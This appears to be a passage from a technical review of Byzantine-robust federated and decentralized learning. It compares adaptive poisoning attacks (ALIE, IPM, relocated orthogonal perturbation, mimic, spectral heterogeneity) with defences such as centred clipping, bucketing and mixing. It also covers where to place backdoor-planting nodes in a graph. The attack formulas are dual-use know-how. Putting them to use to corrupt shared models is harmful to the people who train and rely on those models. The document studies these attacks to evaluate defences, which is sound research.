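In the MNIST runs with FedSGD, the defence removed 36 of the 80 honest workers and none of the 20 adversarial ones, raising the adversarial share from 20% to 31%. The FEMNIST results are weak evidence about the adaptive attack, because FLDetector had already missed every noisy worker on that dataset. Khan and colleagues tested 32 combinations of dataset, algorithm and share of attackers. They write that FLDetector caught every attacker in only one combination, but their results show two, both on CIFAR-10 with FedSGD and with no more than 10% of workers adversarial.

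These figures measure evasion, but a successful attack must also do harm. A worker that sent exactly the predicted update would escape detection but do little harm. Khan and colleagues examined the harm indirectly using FedRecover, which reconstructs a clean model after the server has removed the attackers. On FEMNIST, the attack had lowered accuracy from 82% to 66%. When they assumed that the detector missed 30% of adversarial workers and wrongly removed 30% of honest ones, FedRecover reached only 67%, or 70% with more initial rounds of exact updates.

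### The precedent from adversarial examples

Designing an attack for each defence is a practice that comes from research on adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that a trained model misclassifies them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences whose inventors had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. No single method worked against all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each defence requires its own analysis. By that standard, a grid search such as Opt-ALIE is a useful minimum, but it adjusts only one number and cannot discover that a defence like FLDetector relies on predictions that the attacker can copy.

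Khan and colleagues recommend the same practice for federated learning, together with the strongest existing attacks. Researchers can easily neglect it when they propose an attack and a remedy together. Fang and colleagues designed a check that removes the $f$ updates with the worst effect on the loss for 100 validation images. With this check, the trimmed mean's error under their attack fell from 23% to 12%, the same as without an attack. But they had optimised the attack against the trimmed mean alone. An attacker who knew about the check would look for vectors that pass both, so the 12% is weak evidence that the combination is safe. Krum with the same check still had an error of 58%.

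Optimised attacks have not always been the strongest in later evaluations. Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences and reported average accuracy across the defences. The middle column covers both data splits and both training algorithms they used, and the last covers FedSGD with heterogeneous data.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, all settings | MNIST, heterogeneous, FedSGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 93.7% |
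| Gaussian noise | 50.3% | 66.2% |
| Sign flipping | 54.2% | 42.3% |
| ALIE | 70.1% | 31.6% |
| IPM | 65.5% | 42.1% |
| Fang and colleagues' attack | 50.5% | 45.9% |
| Min-Max | 65.7% | 27.6% |
| Min-Sum | 65.7% | 26.0% |

On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise did more damage on average than Min-Max or Min-Sum. Zhang and colleagues suggest that too many constraints on evasion can weaken an attack. Min-Max keeps its vectors within the spread of the honest updates even when the defence would accept much larger ones, while Gaussian noise does damage under every defence that fails to limit large updates. On MNIST with heterogeneous data, the honest updates lie further apart, so Min-Max and Min-Sum can deviate further and are the two strongest attacks.

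Averages over 17 defences show which ready-made attack does the most damage to an unfamiliar defence, but not how much accuracy any one defence would keep against an attacker who had studied it. Min-Max and Min-Sum use no knowledge of the defence, and the version of Fang and colleagues' attack that Zhang and colleagues describe was designed for Krum and transfers poorly to other rules.

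## Attacks that exploit repeated rounds and differences in data

An optimised attack maximises the damage to the aggregate within a single round. An attacker can also succeed with shifts too small for the server to reject, if they point in the same direction every round. If honest workers hold different data, an attacker can do harm even by sending a copy of an honest worker's update.

### Small biases that add up

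In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi prove that a server which ignores earlier rounds cannot fully remove the error that adversarial workers cause, however long it trains. The proof constructs two training problems that have different solutions but give the server the same numbers in every round.

A small version has ten workers and a model with one parameter $w$. In the all-honest case, each worker's gradient is $w-10$ with a probability of 10% and $w$ otherwise. The true gradient is the mean, $w-1$, so the best value of $w$ is 1. In the attacked case, eight honest workers always send $w$, and the best value is 0. Each round, the two adversarial workers, 9 and 10, randomly draw how many of the ten workers would have sent $w-10$ in the all-honest case, then send that many copies of $w-10$ between them. The table shows four rounds starting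 from $w=0$ with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Round | Low values | Senders, all-honest case | Senders, attacked case | $w$ with plain average | $w$ with median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Worker 4 | Worker 10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | Worker 9 | Worker 10 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | None | None | 0.17 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | Workers 2 and 7 | Workers 9 and 10 | 0.35 | 0 |

A server that receives only the values cannot distinguish the two cases. The median keeps $w$ at 0, which is correct in the attacked case but wrong by 1 if everyone is honest. The plain average moves $w$ towards 1, which is correct only if everyone is honest. In the attacked case, the average moves $w$ by at most 0.2 in each of these four rounds, but $w$ ends up about 1 away from the best value. A rule that settled at 0.5 would be wrong in both cases.

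The error stops growing when the honest gradient, which increases with $w$, balances the bias. For a loss with curvature $\mu$, an average bias of $G$ moves the solution by $G/\mu$ and raises the loss by $G^2/(2\mu)$. In the proof, $G$ can be of the order of $\sigma\sqrt{f/n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of an honest gradient, so the unavoidable excess loss is of the order of

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

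Karimireddy and colleagues describe this as eventual divergence. For a fixed $\mu$, however, the theorem gives an error that is finite but never disappears, and it becomes large only if the loss is nearly flat.

In the example, the two attackers cannot imitate the all-honest case when that case would produce three or more low values, which happens in about 7% of rounds. Such rounds become rarer as the number of workers grows. The proof therefore requires $f\ge4(1+\ln T)$ adversarial workers for $T$ rounds, which means at least 32 for 1,000 rounds. Most simulations have far fewer, so the theorem does not cover them even when the same kind of attack succeeds.

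The theorem covers any method that ignores which worker sent which update, even one that stores every past value without the sender's name. If the names are stored too, the attacked case is easy to recognise, because workers 9 and 10 sent all the low values. This only helps if the same workers are adversarial in every round. If the attacker could control different workers each round, the lower bound would apply to every method. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance to prevent such switching.

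An experiment on ALIE, the attack that shifts every entry by a fraction of its standard deviation, confirms that accumulation matters in practice. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, reversed the sign of the shift every other round while training on CIFAR-10 with the trimmed mean. The model converged normally, although the ordinary attack, with shifts of the same size, seriously harms this rule. In ordinary ALIE, the shifts in consecutive rounds pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.94.

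### Worker momentum and centred clipping

As a remedy, Karimireddy and colleagues have each worker send its momentum vector, with weight $\beta$ on the past, instead of its latest gradient. If the noise is independent from round to round, this multiplies the noise variance by about $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$ once the average has settled. The standard deviation falls to 23% of its original value at $\beta=0.9$ and to 7% at $\beta=0.99$. An attack that stays within one standard deviation to avoid detection then has to shrink in the same proportion.

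Momentum also gives the server some information about past rounds without requiring it to keep records. In the all-honest case above, with $\beta=0.9$, each worker's vector would lie about 1 below $w$, give or take 0.7 (ignoring the slow change in $w$). In the attacked case, the eight honest workers would send $w$ exactly. The two adversarial workers can send anything, but they cannot change what the other eight send, so the server no longer receives the same numbers in both cases.

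With identically distributed data and a suitable aggregation rule, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the average squared length of the gradient over $T$ rounds is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac1n+\frac fn\right)} .$$

The bound approaches zero as the number of training rounds grows, halving each time that number quadruples. This requires $\beta$ to be closer to 1 for longer planned runs, so the result does not directly cover the fixed values of $\beta$ that experimenters use.

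For the aggregation rule they propose centred clipping, which starts from the previous round's aggregate $r$ and limits how far each update can pull away from it:

$$F=r+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v_i-r)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert v_i-r\rVert}\right).$$

With $r=1.0$ and a radius $\tau$ of 0.5, the five numbers from the first example, −54.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, differ from $r$ by −55.4, −0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.5. The rule shortens the first difference to −0.5, leaves the others unchanged, and outputs 0.98. No worker can move the output by more than $\tau/n$, which is 0.1 here. Unlike Krum or the median, the rule never discards an honest update completely.

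The formal guarantee for centred clipping is weak. It holds only when at most 10% of workers are adversarial, and its bound on the squared error contains a factor of 4,000, which Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to reduce. Their experiments tested much larger shares of adversarial workers. They trained ResNet-20, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. Five were adversarial, or 11 under inner product manipulation (IPM), the attack that sends a scaled reversal of the honest mean. Momentum generally helped every rule. Centred clipping did best in almost every test, and under ALIE and IPM it performed nearly as well as training without attackers.

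They also reported that accuracy was nearly the same with a radius of 0.1, 10 or 1,000. A radius of 1,000 probably leaves every update unclipped, which turns the rule into a plain average. If so, the result is better evidence that the attacks were mild than that the choice of radius doesn't matter. In Özfatura and colleagues' experiments, training was more likely to diverge at a radius of 10 or more.

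### Relocated orthogonal perturbation

ALIE and IPM build their vectors around the current honest mean, while centred clipping measures distance from the previous aggregate. Özfatura and colleagues argue that this mismatch explains much of the rule's success. Suppose the honest mean lies 4 away from the previous aggregate, and the attacker adds a perturbation of length 3 at right angles to that difference. The adversarial vector is then 5 away from the previous aggregate. With a radius of 1, the rule multiplies the whole difference by 1/5. This leaves 0.8 in the direction of the honest mean and 0.6 in the attacker's direction, so the adversarial worker helps training more than it harms it.

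An attacker who starts from the previous aggregate can spend the whole radius on the perturbation. This is the idea of relocated orthogonal perturbation (ROP). In its main form, every adversarial worker sends

$$b=r+z\,\frac{p_\perp}{\lVert p_\perp\rVert} ,$$

where $r$ is the previous aggregate. To get $p_\perp$, the attacker takes a vector with 1 in every entry and subtracts the part that lies along a target direction. The target is 90% the previous aggregate and 10% the current honest mean. With $z=1$ and a radius of 1, centred clipping passes $b$ unchanged. With a radius of 0.1 it shortens the perturbation but leaves its direction intact.

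The attack's effect accumulates because the attack starts from the same vector every round and removes a part that changes slowly. Momentum, a defence against older attacks, helps this one by making the previous aggregate change even more slowly. ROP also needs little inside knowledge. An attacker that knows the learning rate can recover the previous aggregate from the last two broadcast models. It needs information about other workers only for the honest mean, which contributes little to the target.

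Checking the angle between each update and the previous aggregate might not catch ROP either, and could reject honest updates first. In one set of runs with a radius of 0.1 and $\beta=0.9$, the adversarial update had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the previous aggregate, compared with 0.2 for the honest mean.

The abstract reports a fall in accuracy of up to 33%, but the body of the paper reports larger ones. With 5 of 25 workers adversarial and identically distributed data, ROP lowered accuracy under centred clipping by nearly 35% on CIFAR-10 and by 40% on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. Both results are for $\beta=0.99$. On Fashion-MNIST the fall was only 5% to 7%. The attack also worked against rules that do not use the previous aggregate. When workers held different CIFAR-10 data, it lowered accuracy under the trimmed mean by 35% at $\beta=0.99$.

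The comparison with other attacks is less convincing, because those attacks were weak in this set-up. With 5 adversarial workers among 25, the formula that Özfatura and colleagues use for ALIE gives a strength of only about 0.25 standard deviations. They ran IPM at a strength of 0.2, which under plain averaging only shortens the server's step by 24%. ROP clearly defeats centred clipping, but a stronger version of either older attack might have come closer to matching it.

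Özfatura and colleagues' defence, sequential centred clipping, makes the reference harder to predict. The server sorts the workers by the angle between their updates and the previous aggregate and divides them into clusters. It then forms small buckets, each with one worker drawn at random from each cluster. It averages the first bucket, clips that average around the previous aggregate, and uses the result as the reference for the next bucket. With 25 workers and buckets of three, the reference changes nine times per round. Sorting tends to put identical adversarial updates in the same cluster, and therefore in different buckets.

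At $\beta=0.9$, this rule reached nearly normal accuracy on CIFAR-10 under all the attacks in the study. Özfatura and colleagues claim "complete robustness against ROP", but ROP was designed for a fixed reference. An attacker who knew the new rule could send several different vectors so that its workers were assigned to different clusters and then placed in the same bucket. Özfatura and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen by chance under ALIE, whose vectors stay near the current honest mean.

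Centred clipping can also harm training when every worker is honest. With a radius of 0.1, $\beta=0.99$ and unequal data across workers, it failed to train a normal model.

### Why an outlier is ambiguous when data differ

Suppose five workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 5.0. If their data are identically distributed and honest updates vary by about 0.1, the last update is almost certainly wrong, and the server should aim for 1.0. But if the fifth worker is the only children's hospital in a federation, 5.0 may be an honest update, in which case the correct average is 1.8. The median returns 1.0 in both cases, so if the fifth worker is honest, the median is off by about 0.8 every round. According to *Fixing by Mixing*, the main difficulty of heterogeneous data is that a server can hardly distinguish an adversarial machine from an honest outlier.

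Momentum averages out only what changes from round to round, so it does not solve this problem. Suppose batch noise and lasting differences between workers each have a standard deviation of 1, giving a combined spread of 1.41. Momentum with $\beta=0.9$ lowers this to 1.03, so the attacker can still hide within most of the original spread. If the workers' data were identically distributed, the spread with momentum would be 0.23.

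*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) splits the final error into an optimisation error, which more computation removes, and an error due to adversarial workers, which remains however long training runs. This matches the earlier lower bound for poisoned data. Both results rest on the fact that an outlier may be either malicious or honest.

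Some rules fail even without an attack when honest workers send outlying gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on a version of MNIST in which each digit was half as common as the one before. The 16 workers drew from the same data but used a single image per batch, so in any round their gradients differed as if each worker held one class. Models trained with the median, the geometric median or Krum learned only the two most common digits and reached 75% accuracy, those digits' share of the images. Models trained with the trimmed mean or centred clipping did not have this limit.

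Attacks tend to do more damage when workers' data differ. In *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026), IPM lowered one defence's best accuracy from 91.0% to 82.7% on identically distributed data, a loss of 8 percentage points. With a strongly unequal split (Dirichlet parameter α = 0.2), accuracy fell from 84.2% to 66.9%, a loss of 17 points. In those runs 70% of the workers were adversarial, and no rule that relies only on the updates can guarantee to withstand that many.

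### Copying an honest worker

In the mimic attack, all adversarial workers send a copy of one honest worker's update. Since the update is genuine, no check of its length, direction or plausibility can exclude it without also excluding the honest worker. The copies do harm because they make one worker's data count several times.

In an extreme example, ten honest workers each hold images of a different digit. For simplicity, each update has ten entries, with 10 in the entry for the worker's own digit and 0 elsewhere. The honest mean is 1 in every entry. Two adversarial workers copy the update from the worker with the 7s. The last two rows of the table add steps the server can take before it runs Krum.

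| Aggregation | Entry for 7 | Other nine entries | Squared distance from honest mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.5 | 0.83 each | 2.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.25 | 0 | 9.1 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Krum | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Bucketing in pairs, then Krum | 5 | 5 in one, 0 in eight | 40 |
| Nearest-neighbour mixing, then Krum | 1 to 3 | 1 in at least seven | At most 6 |

Krum selects the copied update because its two duplicates are at distance zero from it, which lowers its score. With $n=12$ and $f=2$, each score is the sum of the squared distances to the eight nearest neighbours, and any two different honest updates are a squared distance of 200 apart. The copied update therefore scores 6 × 200 = 1,200, and every other update scores 8 × 200 = 1,600.

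Krum's error is 90 with or without the attack, because any honest update it could select is equally far from the mean. But the copies make Krum select the 7s every time. Without them, batch noise would determine which update Krum selects, and the model would learn all ten digits over many rounds. With the trimmed mean, the model also learns only the 7s, but more slowly.

Plain averaging suffers least. If the attackers copy worker $k$, the average becomes

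$$\bar v+\frac fn\,(v_k-\bar v) ,$$

so it moves only a fraction $f/n$ of the way from the honest mean to the copied update. On identically distributed data, mimic does almost no harm to any of these rules, because the difference $v_k-\bar v$ is batch noise and changes direction every round.

Researchers still use the attack. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) tests its defence against mimic, ALIE, IPM and a reversal of the honest mean.

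### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Both defences make the updates more alike before the server applies a robust rule. In bucketing, the server shuffles the workers every round, divides them into buckets of $s$, and applies the rule only to the bucket averages. C4DT's *Byzantine-Robust NonIID optimizer*, a page on code from Martin Jaggi's laboratory at EPFL, explains that bucketing reduces the effective variance caused by unequal data, so standard rules work again. Averaging $s$ randomly chosen honest updates divides their variance by about $s$.

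In the ten-digit example, grouping workers into buckets of two halves the squared distance between averages that share no digit, from 200 to 100. Krum still selects a bucket that contains the 7s, but half of that bucket's average comes from another worker. Because the server reshuffles the workers every round, each of the other digits is eventually paired with the 7s.

Bucketing can increase the share of bad inputs, since one adversarial worker is enough to contaminate a bucket. If two of 12 workers are adversarial (17%), grouping the workers in pairs can contaminate two of the six buckets (33%), and Krum's condition $n>2f+2$ no longer holds. In general, buckets of size $s$ can increase the adversarial share by a factor of $s$. With buckets of two, any rule that needs an honest majority therefore tolerates less than 25% adversarial workers.

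Nearest-neighbour mixing, the method of *Fixing by Mixing*, avoids this cost. The server replaces each update by

$$y_i=\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j\in M_i}v_j ,$$

where $M_i$ contains the $n-f$ updates closest to $v_i$, including $v_i$ itself. All $n$ vectors remain, so the adversarial share of the inputs does not grow. In the example, each mixed vector is an average of ten updates. At most three of them come from the 7s, and at least seven other digits contribute one each. Whichever vector Krum selects, its squared distance from the honest mean is at most 6. The drawback is speed, because the server has to compute the distance between every pair of updates.

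*Fixing by Mixing* includes MNIST tests with 4 of 17 workers adversarial, α set to 0.1, 1 and 10, and five attacks, one of which is mimic. According to *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025), both bucketing and mixing work well when few updates are adversarial but lose much of their performance when the share is high. Mixing cannot identify whether a distant group of updates comes from an honest minority. If an honest worker has few similar neighbours, most of its mixed vector comes from workers whose updates differ from its own.

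### Recalibrating attacks for unequal data

Reusing ALIE and IPM on heterogeneous data without changing their strength may test a defence too weakly. In the ten-digit example, the honest values in each entry are nine zeros and a ten, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. At a strength of 1, ALIE sends either 4 or −2 in every entry. The trimmed mean discards −2 because it lies below every honest value, and returns 0, as it would without an attack. If the attackers send 4, the trimmed mean returns 0.5, which is closer to the honest mean. The attack improves the aggregate because the formula for its strength assumes normally distributed values, and the honest values here are far from normal.

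*Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) examines this problem on standard benchmark datasets divided in several ways. ALIE and IPM became much more effective once their strength matched the variance of unequal data. They often did more damage than Min-Max and Min-Sum, which search for the largest perturbation within the spread of honest updates. The paper concludes that existing defences can degrade dramatically, and a workshop version of the same title warns that poorly calibrated attacks may create "a false sense of security".

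In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, Min-Max and Min-Sum did more damage than ALIE and IPM on heterogeneous MNIST data. That ranking may partly reflect how well each attack's strength suited the data. Even if the strength is recalibrated, a fixed setting can still be wrong for a particular aggregation rule.

Other researchers use a search to set the attack's strength. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) uses a line search to maximise the impact of its ALIE and IPM variants on unequally divided MNIST data. The 2026 paper on differential privacy searches for the most damaging strength of IPM in every round but takes the strength of ALIE from the normal formula, so its ALIE results may understate the danger when workers' data differ.

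A test that aggregates one set of identically distributed updates and measures the distance from the honest mean would miss most of these effects. ALIE would get the same score with a constant sign as with an alternating one, although only the constant sign prevented normal training. Mimic would appear almost harmless. The test would also not show the benefit of momentum, because after one round a momentum vector is only a scaled-down gradient with the same relative noise. To find these weaknesses, an experimenter has to train for many rounds with the same adversarial workers, give the honest workers different data, and tune each attack's strength to those data.

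## Simulating adversarial nodes in networks without a central server

In all the attacks described so far, a server receives every update and sends everyone the same model. In systems without a server, each machine, or node, keeps its own copy of the model and exchanges parameters directly with a few neighbours. The links between nodes form a graph, and the harm an adversarial node can do depends on its place in that graph.

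### Gossip training

The usual method is called gossip. In each round, a node takes a gradient step on its own data, sends the resulting parameters to its neighbours, and moves its own parameters towards theirs. If $x_i$ is the parameter vector of node $i$ and $N_i$ its set of neighbours, the second step is

$$x_i\leftarrow x_i-\rho\sum_{j\in N_i}(x_i-x_j),$$

where $\rho$ is a small step size. If every node is honest and a path of links leads from each node to every other, repeating this step brings all nodes to the average of their starting values. No node has to see all the updates.

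Plain gossip is as fragile as plain averaging. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) notes that a single adversarial neighbour can drive a node to any value, and the node then spreads the poisoned parameters further. An adversarial node can also send each neighbour a different message, because no server compares them. This can keep honest nodes from agreeing on one model, so that they learn little from one another's data. To simulate such an attacker, the program has to call the attack function separately for each recipient in every round, instead of once per round.

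### Two clusters and one link

Suppose nodes 1 to 4 are all linked to one another, as are nodes 5 to 8, and a single link between nodes 4 and 5 joins the two clusters. Honest nodes in the first cluster hold the value 0, and those in the second hold 10. One node in the first cluster is adversarial and sends each neighbour that neighbour's own current value, which no rule can reject as an outlier.

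Moving the attacker from node 1 to node 4 changes the outcome, even though the attack and the honest average stay the same. When the attacker is node 1, the honest node 4 carries values across the link, and all seven honest nodes eventually settle at their average, 5.7. When the attacker is node 4, three honest nodes stay at 0 and four at 10 forever.

A robust rule does not solve the problem. Suppose each node takes the median of its own value and its neighbours' values. Node 5 receives 0 from node 4 and 10 from its other neighbours, so it stays at 10, and node 4 stays at 0 for the same reason. The clusters never agree, even if all eight nodes are honest. Node 5 learns about the first cluster only from node 4, and a node that must withstand one false neighbour has to ignore anything that only one neighbour reports.

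### A breakdown threshold for graphs

Gaucher and colleagues derive a general limit from the number of adversarial neighbours and the connections between honest nodes. Let $a$ be the largest number of adversarial neighbours of any honest node, with all links weighted equally. Let $\mu_2$ be the algebraic connectivity of the honest part of the graph, which is the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian, a matrix with each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each link. This eigenvalue is zero if the honest nodes fall into separate groups, and small if only a few links connect them. In the example, $\mu_2$ is about 0.40 if node 1 is the attacker and 0 if node 4 is.

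Gaucher and colleagues call a method robust if it always brings the honest nodes closer, on average, to their initial mean. They prove that no method can guarantee this for every graph with given values of $a$ and $\mu_2$ unless

$$2a<\mu_2 .$$

If every node has a link to every other, then $a=f$ and $\mu_2=n-f$, so the condition becomes $n>3f$. The Byzantine generals problem requires the same two-thirds majority, whereas training with an honest server requires only $n>2f$.

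The proof uses three groups of $m$ nodes. Each node is linked to every other node in its group and to $k$ nodes in each of the other two groups. One group is adversarial, but the honest nodes are not given its identity.

1. Suppose group 1 holds $x$, group 2 reports $x$ and group 3 reports $y$. If group 3 is the adversarial one, the honest nodes already agree, so a robust method must leave group 1 at $x$.
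2. Group 1 would receive the same messages if group 2 were adversarial and group 3 honest. It therefore has to stay at $x$ in that case too.
3. Now let groups 1 and 2 be honest and hold $x$ and $y$. Group 3 reports $x$ to group 1 and $y$ to group 2. Neither group moves, and they never agree.

In this graph $a=k$ and $\mu_2=2k$, which is exactly at the limit. Making the groups larger gives each node more honest neighbours but does not help, because the extra neighbours are all in that node's own group. The third step also requires an attacker that can send different messages to different recipients.

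Gaucher and colleagues' own rule, CS₊, shortens any difference $x_i-x_j$ longer than the $2a$-th longest to that length, then adds up all the differences. They prove it robust for $4a<\mu_2$, which allows just under a fifth of the nodes to be adversarial when every node is linked to every other. For a rule that instead discards the $a$ longest differences, their proof requires $8a<\mu_2$, which allows just under a ninth.

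### Attacks on agreement

Dissensus, an earlier attack, pushes each honest node away from its honest neighbours. An adversarial neighbour of node $i$ sends

$$x_i+z_i\sum_{j\ \text{honest}}(x_i-x_j),$$

where the sum covers the honest neighbours of node $i$ and $z_i$ sets the strength. In the two-cluster example with node 1 as the attacker and $z_i=1$, node 4 receives −10, which cancels the pull from node 5. Node 4 stays at 0 and slowly draws the second cluster down to 0 as well. The honest nodes end up agreeing, but everything the second cluster knew is lost.

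Dissensus maximises disagreement one step ahead, but some disagreements disappear quickly. With $\rho=0.19$ and node 1 repeating each neighbour's value, the gap between the clusters shrinks by about 8% per round, while every other pattern of disagreement shrinks by at least 57%. Gaucher and colleagues designed the spectral heterogeneity attack to target the slowest pattern. The eigenvector of $\mu_2$ gives each node a number, typically positive on one side of the graph's weakest point and negative on the other. The attacker pushes the two sides apart along this pattern.

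They also had to adapt older attacks. ALIE normally starts from the mean of all honest vectors, but on a sparse graph that mean may be far from every vector in a node's neighbourhood, so a robust rule would easily remove the malicious vector. Their version starts from the recipient's own parameters and searches separately for the attack strength that does the most damage to each recipient.

To compare the attacks with the theorem, Gaucher and colleagues used two groups of 13 honest nodes, linking each node to all the others in its group and to 8 nodes in the other group. This is the honest part of the graph in the proof, with $\mu_2=16$. On this graph, CS₊ has a guarantee for up to 3 adversarial neighbours per honest node, and no method can have a guarantee for 8 or more. They varied the number of adversarial neighbours from 1 to 11, both in a task where nodes only averaged vectors and in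 training on MNIST digits.

Spectral heterogeneity disrupted three of the four rules more than dissensus or ALIE did, while CS₊ held up well. Gaucher and colleagues report that the existing methods broke down in the order the theory predicted, and that some methods failed before the theoretical limit. The experiments are most informative between 3 and 8, where neither theorem establishes whether CS₊ works. A failure in that range would show that its limit is below 8, but survival might only mean that the attack was too weak. The MNIST runs used only one random seed. On other graphs, a method may still work above the threshold, because some graphs may tolerate more attackers than the worst graph with the same $\mu_2$.

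Even where the guarantee holds, the nodes may agree on the wrong model. Each gossip step reduces disagreement but lets the attacker shift the honest nodes' mean a little, and these shifts add up. For this graph with one adversarial neighbour per node, the bound for CS₊ allows the square of the total shift to reach about twice the initial variance between honest nodes.

### Choosing the attackers' positions

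In *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026) let the attacker choose which nodes to compromise. There are about 2.1 million ways to place five attackers among 50 nodes, far too many to train a model for each. They therefore score a placement from the graph alone. Let $W$ be the matrix of weights with which nodes average. Entry $(i,k)$ of $W^t$ is the weight that reaches node $i$ from node $k$ over $t$ rounds. The score for $T$ rounds is

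$$\Phi_T=\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\ \sum_{k\ \text{adversarial}}(W^t)_{ik}.$$

A greedy search adds one attacker at a time, always the one that raises the score most. A second search then swaps single attackers for honest nodes until no swap improves the score. Since the weights from each node sum to one, a placement scores highly if little of the attackers' influence flows back to them. This favours attackers that are far apart and have many neighbours.

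Gabrielli and Tolomei tested the placements on six kinds of graph. Each graph had 50 nodes, five of them adversarial, and nodes had four to five neighbours on average. The nodes trained on identically distributed MNIST data for 30 rounds with plain averaging. In one attack, the adversarial nodes added the same long vector to their parameters. In the other, they planted a backdoor by training on images that had a white square in one corner and were labelled 0. The table compares random placement with the result of the swap search.

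| Graph | Accuracy lost, random (points) | Accuracy lost, chosen (points) | Backdoor success, random | Backdoor success, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten small cliques in a ring | 18.2 | 21.2 | 38.6% | 44.0% |
| Ten cliques, each linked to four others (Dragonfly) | 19.8 | 20.8 | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| Points linked to nearby points | 15.2 | 20.6 | 32.3% | 48.9% |
| Five equal communities with unevenly connected nodes | 16.1 | 21.3 | 27.2% | 64.7% |
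| A few hubs (scale-free) | 14.1 | 20.5 | 19.7% | 59.5% |
| Dense core, sparse periphery | 13.1 | 20.8 | 17.0% | 60.6% |

Position matters most in graphs with hubs or a core, which random placement often misses, and little in the first two graphs, where most nodes are in similar places. Compromising the nodes with the most neighbours works nearly as well on some graphs, but on the graph of nearby points this had a backdoor success of only 29.3%, no better than random placement. The random figures are imprecise because they come from only five placements per graph, but the gap on the core-periphery graph is far larger than the uncertainty.

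How well a defence performs can depend on where the attackers are in the network. In BALANCE, a node accepts a neighbour's model only if that model is close enough to its own. Gabrielli and Tolomei reproduced two graphs from the original BALANCE evaluation, with 4 adversarial nodes among 20, and changed only the positions of the adversarial nodes. Backdoor success rose from 39.2% to 99.8% on a random graph and from 16.0% to 82.4% on a ring. If each node in a ring has two neighbours, any two attackers that are not adjacent split the honest nodes into disconnected groups, so proofs that assume the honest nodes are connected no longer apply.

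The score measures how far an attacker's influence spreads when the attacker sends the same vector to all its neighbours, as the attackers in these experiments did. It is not a general measure of how dangerous a position is. In the two-cluster example, with weights set by the paper's formula, node 1 scores 0.21 and node 4 scores 0.23 over two rounds, although only node 4 can separate the clusters completely. The worst positions for an attack meant to stop nodes from agreeing may not be the ones with the highest scores.

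### Does removing the server help?

Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023) argue in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?* that decentralized learning is not more robust. They cite several earlier papers that claim the opposite, including the one that introduced self-centred clipping, a form of centred clipping in which each node uses its own parameters as the reference. They base their argument on four advantages that an attacker has in a decentralized network. The attacker has more influence, because a node with four neighbours gives each of them far more weight than a server gives one worker among thousands. The attacker can also send inconsistent messages, target a single victim, and see its neighbours' individual updates.

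They tested self-centred clipping on MNIST with eight honest nodes and one omniscient attacker. In the "state-override" attack, the attacker applies the earlier formula for controlling an average to each neighbour separately, with a chosen model as the target. Here the target was a model with all parameters at zero. Clipping slowed the attack but did not stop it. Within 150 passes through the data, every honest node held the target model and accuracy was 9.8%, compared with 63% to 87% without an attack. The version of clipping with the best theoretical guarantee failed faster, because it calculates its limit from distances that the attack increased.

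The later threshold makes these results less surprising. One graph was a torus in which every node had four neighbours. With equal link weights, $\mu_2$ for its honest part is at most 3, but CS₊ would need $\mu_2$ above 4 to tolerate one attacker. In the other graph, a single honest node joined two groups, so $\mu_2$ is at most 1. The attacks show that clipping fails on sparse graphs, but not that every graph without a server is less safe.

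Raynal and colleagues compared gossip with server-based training on a fully connected graph, under an attack that returns slightly noisy updates. Gossip did worse with plain averaging. With robust rules, the attack had no effect and the two accuracies were extremely close, which does not support their claim that robust aggregation leaves a gap. The difference between $n>3f$ and $n>2f$ is better evidence for their position because it holds for any aggregation rule.

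The main argument for removing the server is that participants must trust whoever runs it. Touat and colleagues point out that this operator controls the training objective, the model and the aggregation rule, and that many attacks exploit the server's privileged role. Yet they accept that a server can act as a gatekeeper and that poisoning is harder to detect without one. In their system, Giskard, small committees of nodes jointly compute the median over all participants, so it uses no gossip.

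Giskard shows that nodes without a central server do not necessarily have to judge a handful of neighbours on their own. *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that the training protocol matters more than the shape of the network. Training with a trustworthy server can tolerate more adversarial workers than gossip can, but this comparison is irrelevant if the server cannot be trusted.

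### What a simulation without a server has to report

The effect of attackers depends on the graph and their positions in it, as well as their number. Gabrielli and Tolomei found no common practice for placing attackers in earlier work. Some researchers placed them at random, others by hand, and one paper used the last nodes in the numbering. Experimenters should report the exact graph, how they chose the positions, and whether the honest nodes remain connected without the attackers. Random positions may suit simulations of accidental faults, but testing a claim about deliberate attacks requires positions chosen to do harm.

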